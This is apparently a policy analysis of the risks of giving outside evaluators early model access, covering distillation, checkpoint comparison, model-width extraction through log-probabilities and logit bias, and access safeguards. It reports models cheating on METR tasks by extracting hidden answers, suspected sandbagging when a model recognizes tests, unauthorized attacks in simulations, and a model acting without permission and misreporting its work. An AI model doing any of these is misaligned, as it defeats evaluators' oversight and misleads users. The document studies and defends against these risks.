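Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic launched a new model, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to its source with high confidence, partly through request metadata, but its announcement doesn't include the underlying records.

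OpenAI had made similar complaints in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. The company described pipelines that combine generated data with heavy cleaning and further training on preferred answers, according to excerpts in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article also notes that many people have accused the American developers themselves of training on others' data without permission.

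*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of these companies' development. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory says that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning.

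The advisory has at least one detail that can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which natolambert considers unlikely because of when the two models came out.

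DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are not known to have replied to Anthropic's figures. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, responding to the September advisory, called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also follow. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a case that supports the point about American companies, in which Thinking Machines reportedly used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to make early training data for its own model.

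Independent critics mostly accept that the companies collected the data, but doubt that it helped them much. In Interconnects, Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible at the scale of training a language model. The other two totals are more substantial. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that they amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, though he wouldn't call it crucial to the Chinese companies' success.

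His main argument is that another model's outputs can't replace the model's own attempts, which it learns from during reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that outputs from leading models are a good way to start a model reasoning, but that Chinese developers wouldn't fall far behind without them.

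The critics have the better case on the size of the effect, because Anthropic's announcement reports how much the companies collected but doesn't estimate how much their models improved as a result. If the figures are accurate, they do show that competitors think a leading model's outputs are worth collecting by the million.

### What an evaluation's transcripts are worth

METR uses a suite of 228 tasks to measure the length of tasks a model can complete. If the model attempts each task eight times, one evaluation produces 1,824 transcripts. That is more than the 1,000 examples used to train s1, but only about 1.2% of the 150,000 exchanges that Lambert considers negligible and about 0.014% of MiniMax's total.

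The evaluation is less similar to s1 than the number of transcripts suggests. The s1 set has 1,000 different questions from 50 subjects, while METR's has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A student model would learn much less from eight attempts at one task than from eight different tasks.

The comparison with DeepSeek's total may err in the opposite direction, by understating the evaluation's output. An agent working on a long task calls the model many times, and each call might count as an exchange. If the average run took 82 calls, METR's 1,824 transcripts would contain about as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Tokens are a fairer unit. If the model wrote 100,000 tokens per run, which is only a guess, the evaluation would yield about 180 million tokens, or roughly 1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

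Long agent runs are nonetheless what competitors want most. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax both targeted tool use and agent work. A run in which a model spends hours finding and fixing a fault shows how it plans, when it tests its work and how it recovers from mistakes. The students in the experiments above learned from single questions and answers, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a model would learn from long runs.

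A rival may value the tasks more than the transcripts. natolambert says prompts are often the hardest part of a training set to get, especially those that come with a working environment for later reinforcement learning. METR's tasks come with such environments. However, the tasks reveal nothing about the developer, and a leak would mainly harm METR, whose tests would lose their value once models had trained on them.

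Many of the runs will fail, because evaluators choose tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Failures don't necessarily spoil a training set. The s1 set contained many wrong answers, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems without removing the 15% that were wrong. But an agent that follows a wrong idea for hours would be a worse example than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and a careful rival would probably discard such runs. If half the runs succeeded, 912 transcripts would be left, many of them repeats of the easiest tasks.

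Knowledge tests produce even less useful training data. Li's 1,400 factual questions, for example, yield answers of a few words each. Without traces, these answers resemble the data that made Zhang's Qwen student model worse.

Transcripts from a helpful-only version pose a different danger because they may contain a working method for a cyberattack or a weapon, which any reader could use without training a model. A rival could also train a model on these transcripts, and that model would learn to comply with harmful requests.

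Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The results of Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. Student models trained on other models' real reasoning about mathematics gave safe replies to at most 22% of harmful requests. But the students had never had refusal training, so the figure mainly shows that this kind of training doesn't transfer safeguards by itself.

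Raw reasoning traces add more to the value of ordinary transcripts than anything else does. Some evaluators receive these traces. No customer could assemble a set of 1,824 agent runs with full reasoning from an unreleased flagship model, even after launch. The set would probably still have only modest value to an established competitor, because it covers so few different tasks. The competitor might gain more from having its researchers read the traces than from training its model on them.

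### Using the access to collect more

An evaluator with bad intentions could collect more outputs than the transcripts of its tests. The lowest customer rate limit for GPT-6 Astra is a million tokens a minute. At that rate, and using Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the evaluator could collect 150,000 exchanges in one to three days and between 1.6 and 4 million in 20 business days, roughly in the range of Moonshot's total. The token budget and the rate limit therefore matter more here than the size of the test suite.

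After launch, any customer could also train a model on the outputs if the developer failed to notice. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that competitors would start within a day. Evaluators with early access to a model that later goes on sale would therefore have a head start of a few weeks. The added exposure is larger for models that are only used internally.

The developer would have a good chance of noticing distillation. Anthropic says the typical signs are huge volumes of highly repetitive prompts in a few areas. According to Help Net Security, the warning signs in the September advisory include nonstop use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. But honest evaluators also send many similar prompts around the clock. The agencies suggest that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers or switch them to a weaker model. If a developer did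 this to an evaluator by mistake, the safety results would be wrong and nobody outside the company would know. Developers who adopt such measures need to exempt evaluators' accounts and tell the evaluators they have done so.

None of the accounts of distillation cited here describes a rival training on an evaluator's outputs. The closest is Anthropic's remark that security research programs were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not name an evaluator, and it was describing people who obtained access under false pretenses. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a company that trained on leaked transcripts would have a strong reason to hide it.

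Stored transcripts are also a more plausible target than they used to be. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. An evaluator's archive would suit these buyers well, particularly if it included raw traces. A sale or theft would leave no sign in the developer's query logs, because the evaluator would have made every request for a proper reason.

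## Judging a developer's progress from successive checkpoints

A few test scores may be enough to judge how fast a developer is improving, though a rival would need a huge number of transcripts to train a competitive model. An evaluator can use a single test to measure how good a model is, then repeat it on a later checkpoint to measure how much the developer has gained. Customers can make this comparison only between models that go on sale, which are often months apart.

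### What a second test adds

Suppose a checkpoint saved in March solves 40% of a set of tasks and one saved in May solves 50%. The developer is gaining five percentage points a month. To calculate this rate, the evaluator must know when the developer saved each checkpoint, which may be long before the evaluator received it. If the developer had saved the second checkpoint in April but shared it in May, the true rate would be ten points a month.

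Small gains are easier to detect when both checkpoints answer the same questions. Suppose the first gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the second gets 720. If each had answered a different set of questions, chance alone would often produce a gap of 20. If both answered the same set, the evaluator might find that the second checkpoint solved 50 questions the first had failed and failed 30 the first had solved. If the two were equally good, those 80 changes would split about evenly between gains and losses, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √80 ≈ 9. The observed difference of 20 is more than twice that, so the improvement is probably real.

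Scores by subject show which skills the developer is working on. If coding rises by 15 points while chemistry and history stay flat, the developer has probably been training the model on coding. Behavior can change sharply too. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports UK AISI simulations that tested whether OpenAI's models would attack software suppliers without permission. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. An evaluator who saw such a rise might suspect that the developer had started rewarding models more heavily for finishing tasks, though the scores alone couldn't confirm it.

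An evaluator can also look for signs that a release is near. Gains between checkpoints may shrink, refusals may appear where there were none, and the length of the hidden instructions may stop changing. The developer may also say that a checkpoint is final, as OpenAI did with the one it supplied for METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a model that looks finished may never go on sale, as OpenAI's customers learned in September 2026.

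### Combining scores with the tokenizer and cutoff

An evaluator can infer more about a developer's methods from test scores when they also know whether the tokenizer and the training cutoff have changed. The table gives the most likely explanation for some common combinations. "Base" means the network after pretraining, before the developer trains it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

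| Tokenizer | Cutoff | Scores | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reasoning and coding up, obscure facts flat | Further training on the same base |
| Same | Same | One subject up sharply, the rest flat | Training aimed at that subject |
| Same | Later | Recent events up, little else | Newer data added to the same base |
| Same | Later | Everything up, including obscure facts | A new and probably larger base |
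| New | Later | Everything up, including obscure facts | A new base, with more certainty |

The first row is the most useful to a rival, because it suggests that the developer has found a way to improve a model without paying for another pretraining run. Questions about obscure facts help distinguish the rows because, as Li found, a model's recall of such facts depends mainly on its size.

Each result could have other explanations. The developer might have trained a new network of the same size on the old data, which would also produce the result in the first row. Test questions might have leaked into the training data and raised the score in one subject. The second checkpoint might refuse less often, or have its safety filters switched off. METR received both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of it. An evaluator who compared the railfree version of one model with the ordinary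 version of the next could mistake a difference in safeguards for a difference in skill.

The later checkpoint might score higher because it wrote more before answering. UK AISI finds that scores in its simulated cyberattacks keep rising as it allows more tokens, and that recent models gain the most from a higher limit. An evaluator can control for this by comparing scores at equal token use. Leaked questions could also raise the score. They are harder to rule out, and the best check is to write new questions.

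### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI compared two checkpoints of the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

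Doubling the success rate looks like a large improvement, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce the gap. The two checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, any nine of the 20 attempts would be as likely as any other to be the successful ones. The probability that exactly three fall in the first group of ten is:

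C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 120 × 210 / 167,960 ≈ 0.150

C(10,3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts out of ten. Adding the probabilities of two, one and no successes in the first group gives 0.185. A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by this much or more in about 37% of such comparisons, so the completions alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better.

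The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes for a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05, since eight would give 0.07. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 50 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the 100 attempts across both checkpoints could take 10 billion tokens, or a week of querying at the rate limit for GPT-6 Astra's lowest customer tier.

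The token budgets appear to match, since UK AISI ran the first checkpoint with 100 million tokens per attempt and its May post gives the same maximum for these simulations. Neither post confirms that the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and act in several steps, stayed the same.

The number of steps completed could be more informative than the number of successes, because an attempt that fails at step 30 is much better than one that fails at step 5. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. UK AISI plots the newer checkpoint's average in a chart but doesn't give the number. An assessor who reads it off the chart should compare it with about 26, not 22. The first checkpoint's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failures averaged about 18. Six complete attempts and four failures averaging 18 steps would average about 26 overall.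 Only a figure clearly above that would show that the newer checkpoint also got further when it failed.

The first checkpoint couldn't complete a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment called Cooling Tower, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts (UK AISI doesn't give the number), an exact test on both simulations together gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

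UK AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release. That seems right, and it is also why a developer might worry about repeated access, since the evaluator could see a jump that the developer had not yet announced. A rate of improvement would be much harder to calculate from these results. The posts came out about a month apart, but the dates when Anthropic saved the two checkpoints are unknown.

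### How scoring can outweigh progress

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's rules. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

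| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The third would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

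Depending on the scoring rule, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. UK AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete with 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the 50% horizon grows at the same pace, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 19 months of progress. Even under the usual rule, the interval from 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, or about a year of progress. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as an on-trend improvement over GPT-5-Thinking, was more precise, but its interval of 75 to 350 minutes still covers about nine months of progress. Evaluators therefore couldn't normally use time horizons to distinguish two checkpoints saved a few weeks apart.

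Scoring can also reverse the direction of a comparison. Suppose two checkpoints each attempt the same ten tasks.

| | Older checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 4 | 6 |
| Cheating attempts | 4 | 1 |
| Honest failures | 2 | 3 |
| Success rate, cheating counts as failure | 40% | 60% |
| Success rate, cheating counts as success | 80% | 70% |
| Success rate, cheating discarded | 67% | 67% |

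A newer checkpoint can look better, worse or unchanged depending on how the evaluator scores runs in which the model cheats. The developer may only have taught the model to cheat less, without making it more capable. METR believes that its scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who rewrites the instructions between tests could create an apparent gain. Detected cheating might also fall because the model has learned to hide it.

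METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion a rival would care about most therefore came largely from OpenAI's disclosures and public knowledge.

### Ceilings and hidden ability

A test stops showing progress once every model passes it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses and no planted weakness, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

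GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11, so the two models differ in cost but not in completion rate. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives a median cost of $168 per successful run for the newer model and $429 for the older one. Part of the difference is that OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra. If UK AISI used list prices, the lower price would reduce $429 to $343, and the rest of the fall would mean that the newer model needed about half as many tokens. A setup error gave both models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had planned, which made the test easier but didn't favor either model.

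Models may also do worse on a test than they could, which evaluators call sandbagging when the model holds back in response to being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi goes through OpenAI's system card and finds that outside evaluators disagreed about the gain over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, the model did slightly worse on OpenAI's own tests for its High risk level and slightly better overall on those for the more serious Critical level. SecureBio found both gains and losses, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. In cybersecurity, UK AISI placed the model among the leaders, but the security firm Irregular's results showed no improvement.

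thezvi's best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized the biology tests and made less effort. OpenAI did observe more signs that the model knew when it was being tested than it had with GPT-6 Astra. But different tests measure different skills, and that could explain much of the disagreement without any sandbagging. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests might conclude that OpenAI was racing ahead or that it had stalled. Raw reasoning traces would help to settle the question, although thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra could already recognize a test without mentioning it.

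### Comparing checkpoints with the public trend

Anyone can predict roughly how good next season's models will be. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and by the institute's September 2026 figures the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. An evaluator with two months' early access would expect to see a model that is better by:

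14 × 2/12 ≈ 2.3 points

A rival could have made the same forecast without access, so an evaluator learns very little by confirming it. An evaluator learns more from a departure from the trend. If the new checkpoint were six points ahead of the current best model, it would be 3.7 points above the forecast, or about three months ahead of schedule. A checkpoint with no gain would be just as informative, since a rival who learned of it might decide there was time to catch up.

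In February 2026, for example, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 16% a month. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

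It can be difficult to tell whether a model is on trend even with the developer's own figures. thezvi looked at GPT-6.2 Astra's results on OpenAI's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index and found too few data points to say whether the model was on trend or above it. The model scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's original index. An evaluator with two checkpoints and one set of tests has less data, so they would notice only a large departure from the trend.

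Early knowledge of such a departure also loses its value quickly if the model goes on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and UK AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks later. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-launch version. UK AISI may therefore have known about the improvement before customers did, but probably by weeks at most. That much notice might be more useful to someone trading OpenAI's or a competitor's shares than to a rival laboratory, which can't change its training plans that fast.

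### Models that are tested and never released

If the developer cancels a model, customers never get to use the version the evaluator tested. GPT-6.1 Astra is a possible example. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

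There is no public evidence that an outside evaluator tested the canceled model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends and Eastern Eye both attribute the cancellation to OpenAI's internal testing. Eastern Eye also describes UK AISI's simulated attacks on software suppliers, but those results are for GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations of that same released model by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Outside tests of GPT-6.1 Astra may still have taken place under a confidentiality agreement.

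If an evaluator did test Astra 6.1, some of what they learned would also apply to later products. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale 50 days after the cancellation became public, and customers could then see the total improvement over GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

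Customers can't tell how much of that improvement GPT-6.1 Astra already had. An evaluator who had run the same tests on all three models could, and would also know whether OpenAI had to give up some skill to make the model behave better. That could help a rival facing the same choice between persistence and obedience avoid repeating an expensive mistake. But OpenAI has disclosed what went wrong, so the evaluator's remaining advantage would be knowing how large the problem was.

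## Scoring an access agreement and choosing safeguards

To score an agreement, an assessor takes one inference at a time and asks four questions.

1. Does the interface return the outputs that the inference requires?
2. Do the token budget, the rate limit and the testing period allow enough queries?
3. How large is the error, and would so rough an answer tell a rival anything new?
4. Will customers be able to learn the same thing once the model goes on sale?

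An inference scores 0 if the interface or the budget makes it impossible, if the result would be too rough to matter, or if the developer has already disclosed the fact. It scores 1 if the evaluator can learn something early that customers can learn later, and 2 if customers will never learn it or will learn it only much less precisely.

### Three hypothetical agreements

The three agreements below and all their terms are hypothetical. Each gives evaluators two weeks of access to the final checkpoint, starting six weeks before the planned release, with a limit of 5 billion tokens. The rate limits match those of GPT-6 Astra's lowest customer tier, which would allow about 100 million requests in two weeks.

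- **Text only:** evaluators get what a flagship's customers get, which is text, token counts, their own timings and at most a summary of the reasoning.
- **Extended:** the developer adds log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens (without logit bias), raw reasoning traces and a helpful-only version.
- **On site:** evaluators get the same outputs as in the extended agreement, but work on the developer's machines and leave with only a summary that the developer has checked. The scores count what they could take away, including in their heads.

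| Inference | Required output | Queries or tokens | Error | Customers after release | Text only | Extended | On site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | Log-probabilities | 100 billion–1 trillion tokens without logit bias | 23% on average, about 40% for larger models | Can't learn it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parameter count | Text | 1,400 questions | Factor of 3.2 either way, probably more for flagships | Same estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
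| Whether the tokenizer is new | Token counts | 180 requests | Unknown; too few test cases | Same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training cutoff | Text | About 1,700 questions | Often a few months too early | Same estimate, or a published date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate of progress | Text | 1 billion tokens for ten long attempts at a task | Often several months of progress | Same, for released versions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
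| Material for training a rival | Text, ideally with raw traces | Hundreds of thousands of exchanges | Not applicable | Answers without raw traces | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers to harmful requests | Helpful-only version | A few questions | Not applicable | Only by defeating the safeguards | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The extended agreement scores 0 for the hidden dimension even though it includes log-probabilities. To estimate that dimension, NightVision needs a median of 400 billion tokens, 80 times the assumed budget. Seeing the top 20 tokens hardly helps, because repeating a prompt returns the same 20 and NightVision needs thousands per prompt.

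If logit bias worked, that score could rise to 2. The 40 million queries that were enough for gpt-3.5-turbo would fit into two weeks, and they would fit into the budget if each used at most 125 tokens. A total of 100 million requests would be enough for a model about 1.6 times as wide as gpt-3.5-turbo. A flagship wider than that would need a higher rate limit or more time.

If evaluators under the extended agreement used all 5 billion tokens to collect training material, they would get 200,000 to 500,000 exchanges, at Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is a quarter as many tokens as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains, and it would leave none for safety tests.

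On-site testing protects material that is useful only in bulk, such as 200,000 exchanges, because nobody can memorize that much. It does much less to protect facts that fit into a sentence, such as a model having about two trillion parameters, or a short harmful method that a helpful-only version has explained.

An assessor shouldn't add up the scores. The totals would be 5, 8 and 6, but the text-only agreement's 5 points are all for facts that customers could find out six weeks later. It makes more sense to ask, for each score of 2, who could use the information. A rival would want the raw traces, for example, and an attacker would want the harmful answers. The assessor can then ask whether learning the remaining facts six weeks early would change a rival's plans.

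Every 1 in the table also depends on the model being released. If the developer cancels the model or keeps it for internal use, each 1 becomes a 2.

### What each safeguard blocks

A safeguard is worth its cost only if it lowers a score that matters.

| Safeguard | What it blocks or hinders | What it leaves open | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Cheap recovery of the hidden dimension | NightVision, with a huge budget | Small |
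| Remove log-probabilities | NightVision; makes other extraction costlier | Extraction through logit bias, if it remains | Far more samples to measure rare behavior |
| Add noise to log-probabilities | An exact hidden dimension | Everything inferred from text | Errors that grow with the length of the answer |
| Withhold raw traces | The best training material | Training on answers | Harder to detect deliberate underperformance |
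| Withhold token counts | Tokenizer comparison | Everything else | No comparisons at equal token use |
| Mask response times | Estimates of depth | Size estimates from factual questions | Much slower agent tasks |
| Cap queries | NightVision, bulk collection | Size, cutoff, tokenizer | Missed abilities |
| Limit log retention | Later theft or reuse of transcripts | Everything learned during the test | No later reanalysis |
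| Ban training on outputs | Nothing directly, but gives the developer a legal remedy | All measurements | Almost none if well worded |
| Mark outputs | Nothing directly, but helps trace a leak | All measurements | Possible changes in word choice |
| Host the tests | Removal of transcripts | Facts that people can remember | The developer may see the tests |

None of these safeguards hides what a model knows or how well it performs, because an evaluator learns both from the model's answers. A developer that altered the answers to disguise either would be submitting a different model from the one it plans to sell. Evaluators can therefore still draw inferences from factual questions, questions about dated events, and test scores under any agreement that allows meaningful testing.

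### Restricting log-probabilities and logit bias

Carlini and colleagues write that removing logit bias is perhaps the simplest defense, but some customers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required format or to imitate fine-tuning. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still prevent the extraction.

Merely weakening the two features doesn't work as well. Suppose an interface returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. In the toy model from the beginning, Paris has a probability of 84.4%, and a bias of −1 on Rome raises it to 86.7%. From that small rise, the evaluator can calculate Rome's probability without ever seeing Rome:

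(1 − 0.844 / 0.867) / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.042

This takes one query per logit, four times as many as the team's best method, and is much less precise. A developer could also refuse any request that uses both features at once. Carlini's team found extraction about ten times cheaper with both features than with one, so this rule makes extraction more expensive but does not prevent it.

The developer could instead disguise the model's width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small's width of 768 look like 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with random noise. This barely affects the model's predictions, so an evaluator would lose little. But it is a lot of work to protect a secret of little value to a rival.

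Evaluators lose much more when log-probabilities are removed. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about a million to estimate the rate to within 10%. A single log-probability of −9.2 gives the same information, provided the interface returns it for that token. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) says evaluators also need these probabilities for many standard measures. One is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened.

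Evaluators would prefer to choose which tokens' log-probabilities they see, because a token they need, such as "Sure", may not be among the top 20. But if they could choose any tokens, they could measure the model's hidden dimension. A developer could prevent this by always returning log-probabilities for the same 50 tokens, such as "yes", "no", "Sure" and the letters of multiple-choice answers. A table of the results would then have at most 50 independent columns, so no number of queries would reveal a hidden dimension in the thousands. The list would have to stay the same for the whole agreement, because an evaluator could otherwise combine results from several lists.

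Adding noise is a worse compromise. If the interface adds fresh noise to every reply, an evaluator can cut the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 replies to the same query. The developer would therefore have to add the same noise every time a prompt is repeated. An error of 0.1 in one log-probability changes the probability by only about 10%. Over a 100-token answer, though, independent errors of that size add up to about 1 in log-probability, so the estimated probability of the whole answer could easily be off by a factor of 2.7. Carlini's team did only preliminary experiments with noise, so the amount needed to hide a flagship model's width is unknown.

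### Token counts, response times and query limits

Withholding token counts prevents the tokenizer comparison, unless the interface also lists tokens with their log-probabilities or streams them one at a time. Rounding the counts to the nearest hundred would not prevent it, because an evaluator could submit a word repeated a thousand times and divide the count by a thousand. Reporting only daily totals would work better, but evaluators need a count for each attempt to compare models at equal token use. Since a rival gains little from knowing the tokenizer, the developer should usually report the counts for each attempt.

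Response times are hard to disguise. The formula that Ellis and colleagues use already includes a term for fixed delays, so adding the same delay to every reply doesn't help, and random delays average out over many queries. To disguise them, the developer would have to slow replies to short prompts until they took as much time as replies to long ones. If that added 30 seconds to each call, an agent that makes 500 calls in a row would need over four extra hours per attempt.

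Query caps don't help much against timing either, because more queries hardly improve the estimates for larger models. Limiting prompt length would help, since the method performed badly on two models that couldn't accept long enough inputs, but it would also rule out many long agent tasks. Timing is also of little use without knowing the model's width, so masking response times is rarely worth the trouble.

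Query caps protect against NightVision and bulk collection, but they can easily make a dangerous model look safe. At UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per simulated cyberattack, the assumed budget of 5 billion tokens would allow 50 attempts. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A budget of 500 million tokens would allow only five attempts, and the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

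Limiting the number of requests interferes less with evaluations than limiting tokens, because long agent tasks use many tokens per request, whereas width extraction uses tens of millions of very short requests. A cap of 5 million requests would leave an average of 1,000 tokens for each and would rule out width extraction for any model as wide as gpt-3.5-turbo.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a narrower limit on how often a user can apply logit bias to the same prompt. With five log-probabilities per reply, 800 such queries would give at most 4,000 values, too few to reveal a width of 4,096. The limit has to be the same for models of every width, because a limit that varied with width would reveal it. They also worry that users of a public service could spread their queries over many accounts. That is a smaller problem in an evaluation, where the developer knows who holds each account.

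A short testing period also limits what evaluators can learn. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Shortening the period from four weeks to one would weaken the safety tests far more than the size estimate, because a week is still ample time to ask the 1,400 factual questions used for the estimate.

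### Controlling the transcripts

Raw reasoning traces are the output that most deserves protection, but they are also among the most useful to an evaluator. According to Charnock's team, they help to distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's abilities. For example, if a model writes "I should fail this question" before giving a wrong answer, the evaluator has evidence of deliberate failure that the answer alone would not provide. It therefore makes more sense to control where the traces go than to withhold them.

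An access agreement could limit how long evaluators keep their transcripts. Deleting them after 90 days, for example, would shorten the period in which someone could steal them, but it would also prevent evaluators from rechecking old runs when they discover a new kind of cheating. Letting a third party hold the archive would reduce the risk of theft without destroying the evidence.

Evaluators have the same worry about the developer's logs, which contain their test questions. If those questions end up in training data, the test no longer measures how well a model handles new problems. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems but did not send their fully private set through the company's interface. Some developers offer customers a no-storage setting, but an evaluator may have no way to check that the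 developer honors it.

The two sides' interests conflict here, because a developer that keeps no logs can't look for signs of extraction. Bucknall's team suggests a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. That could work, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

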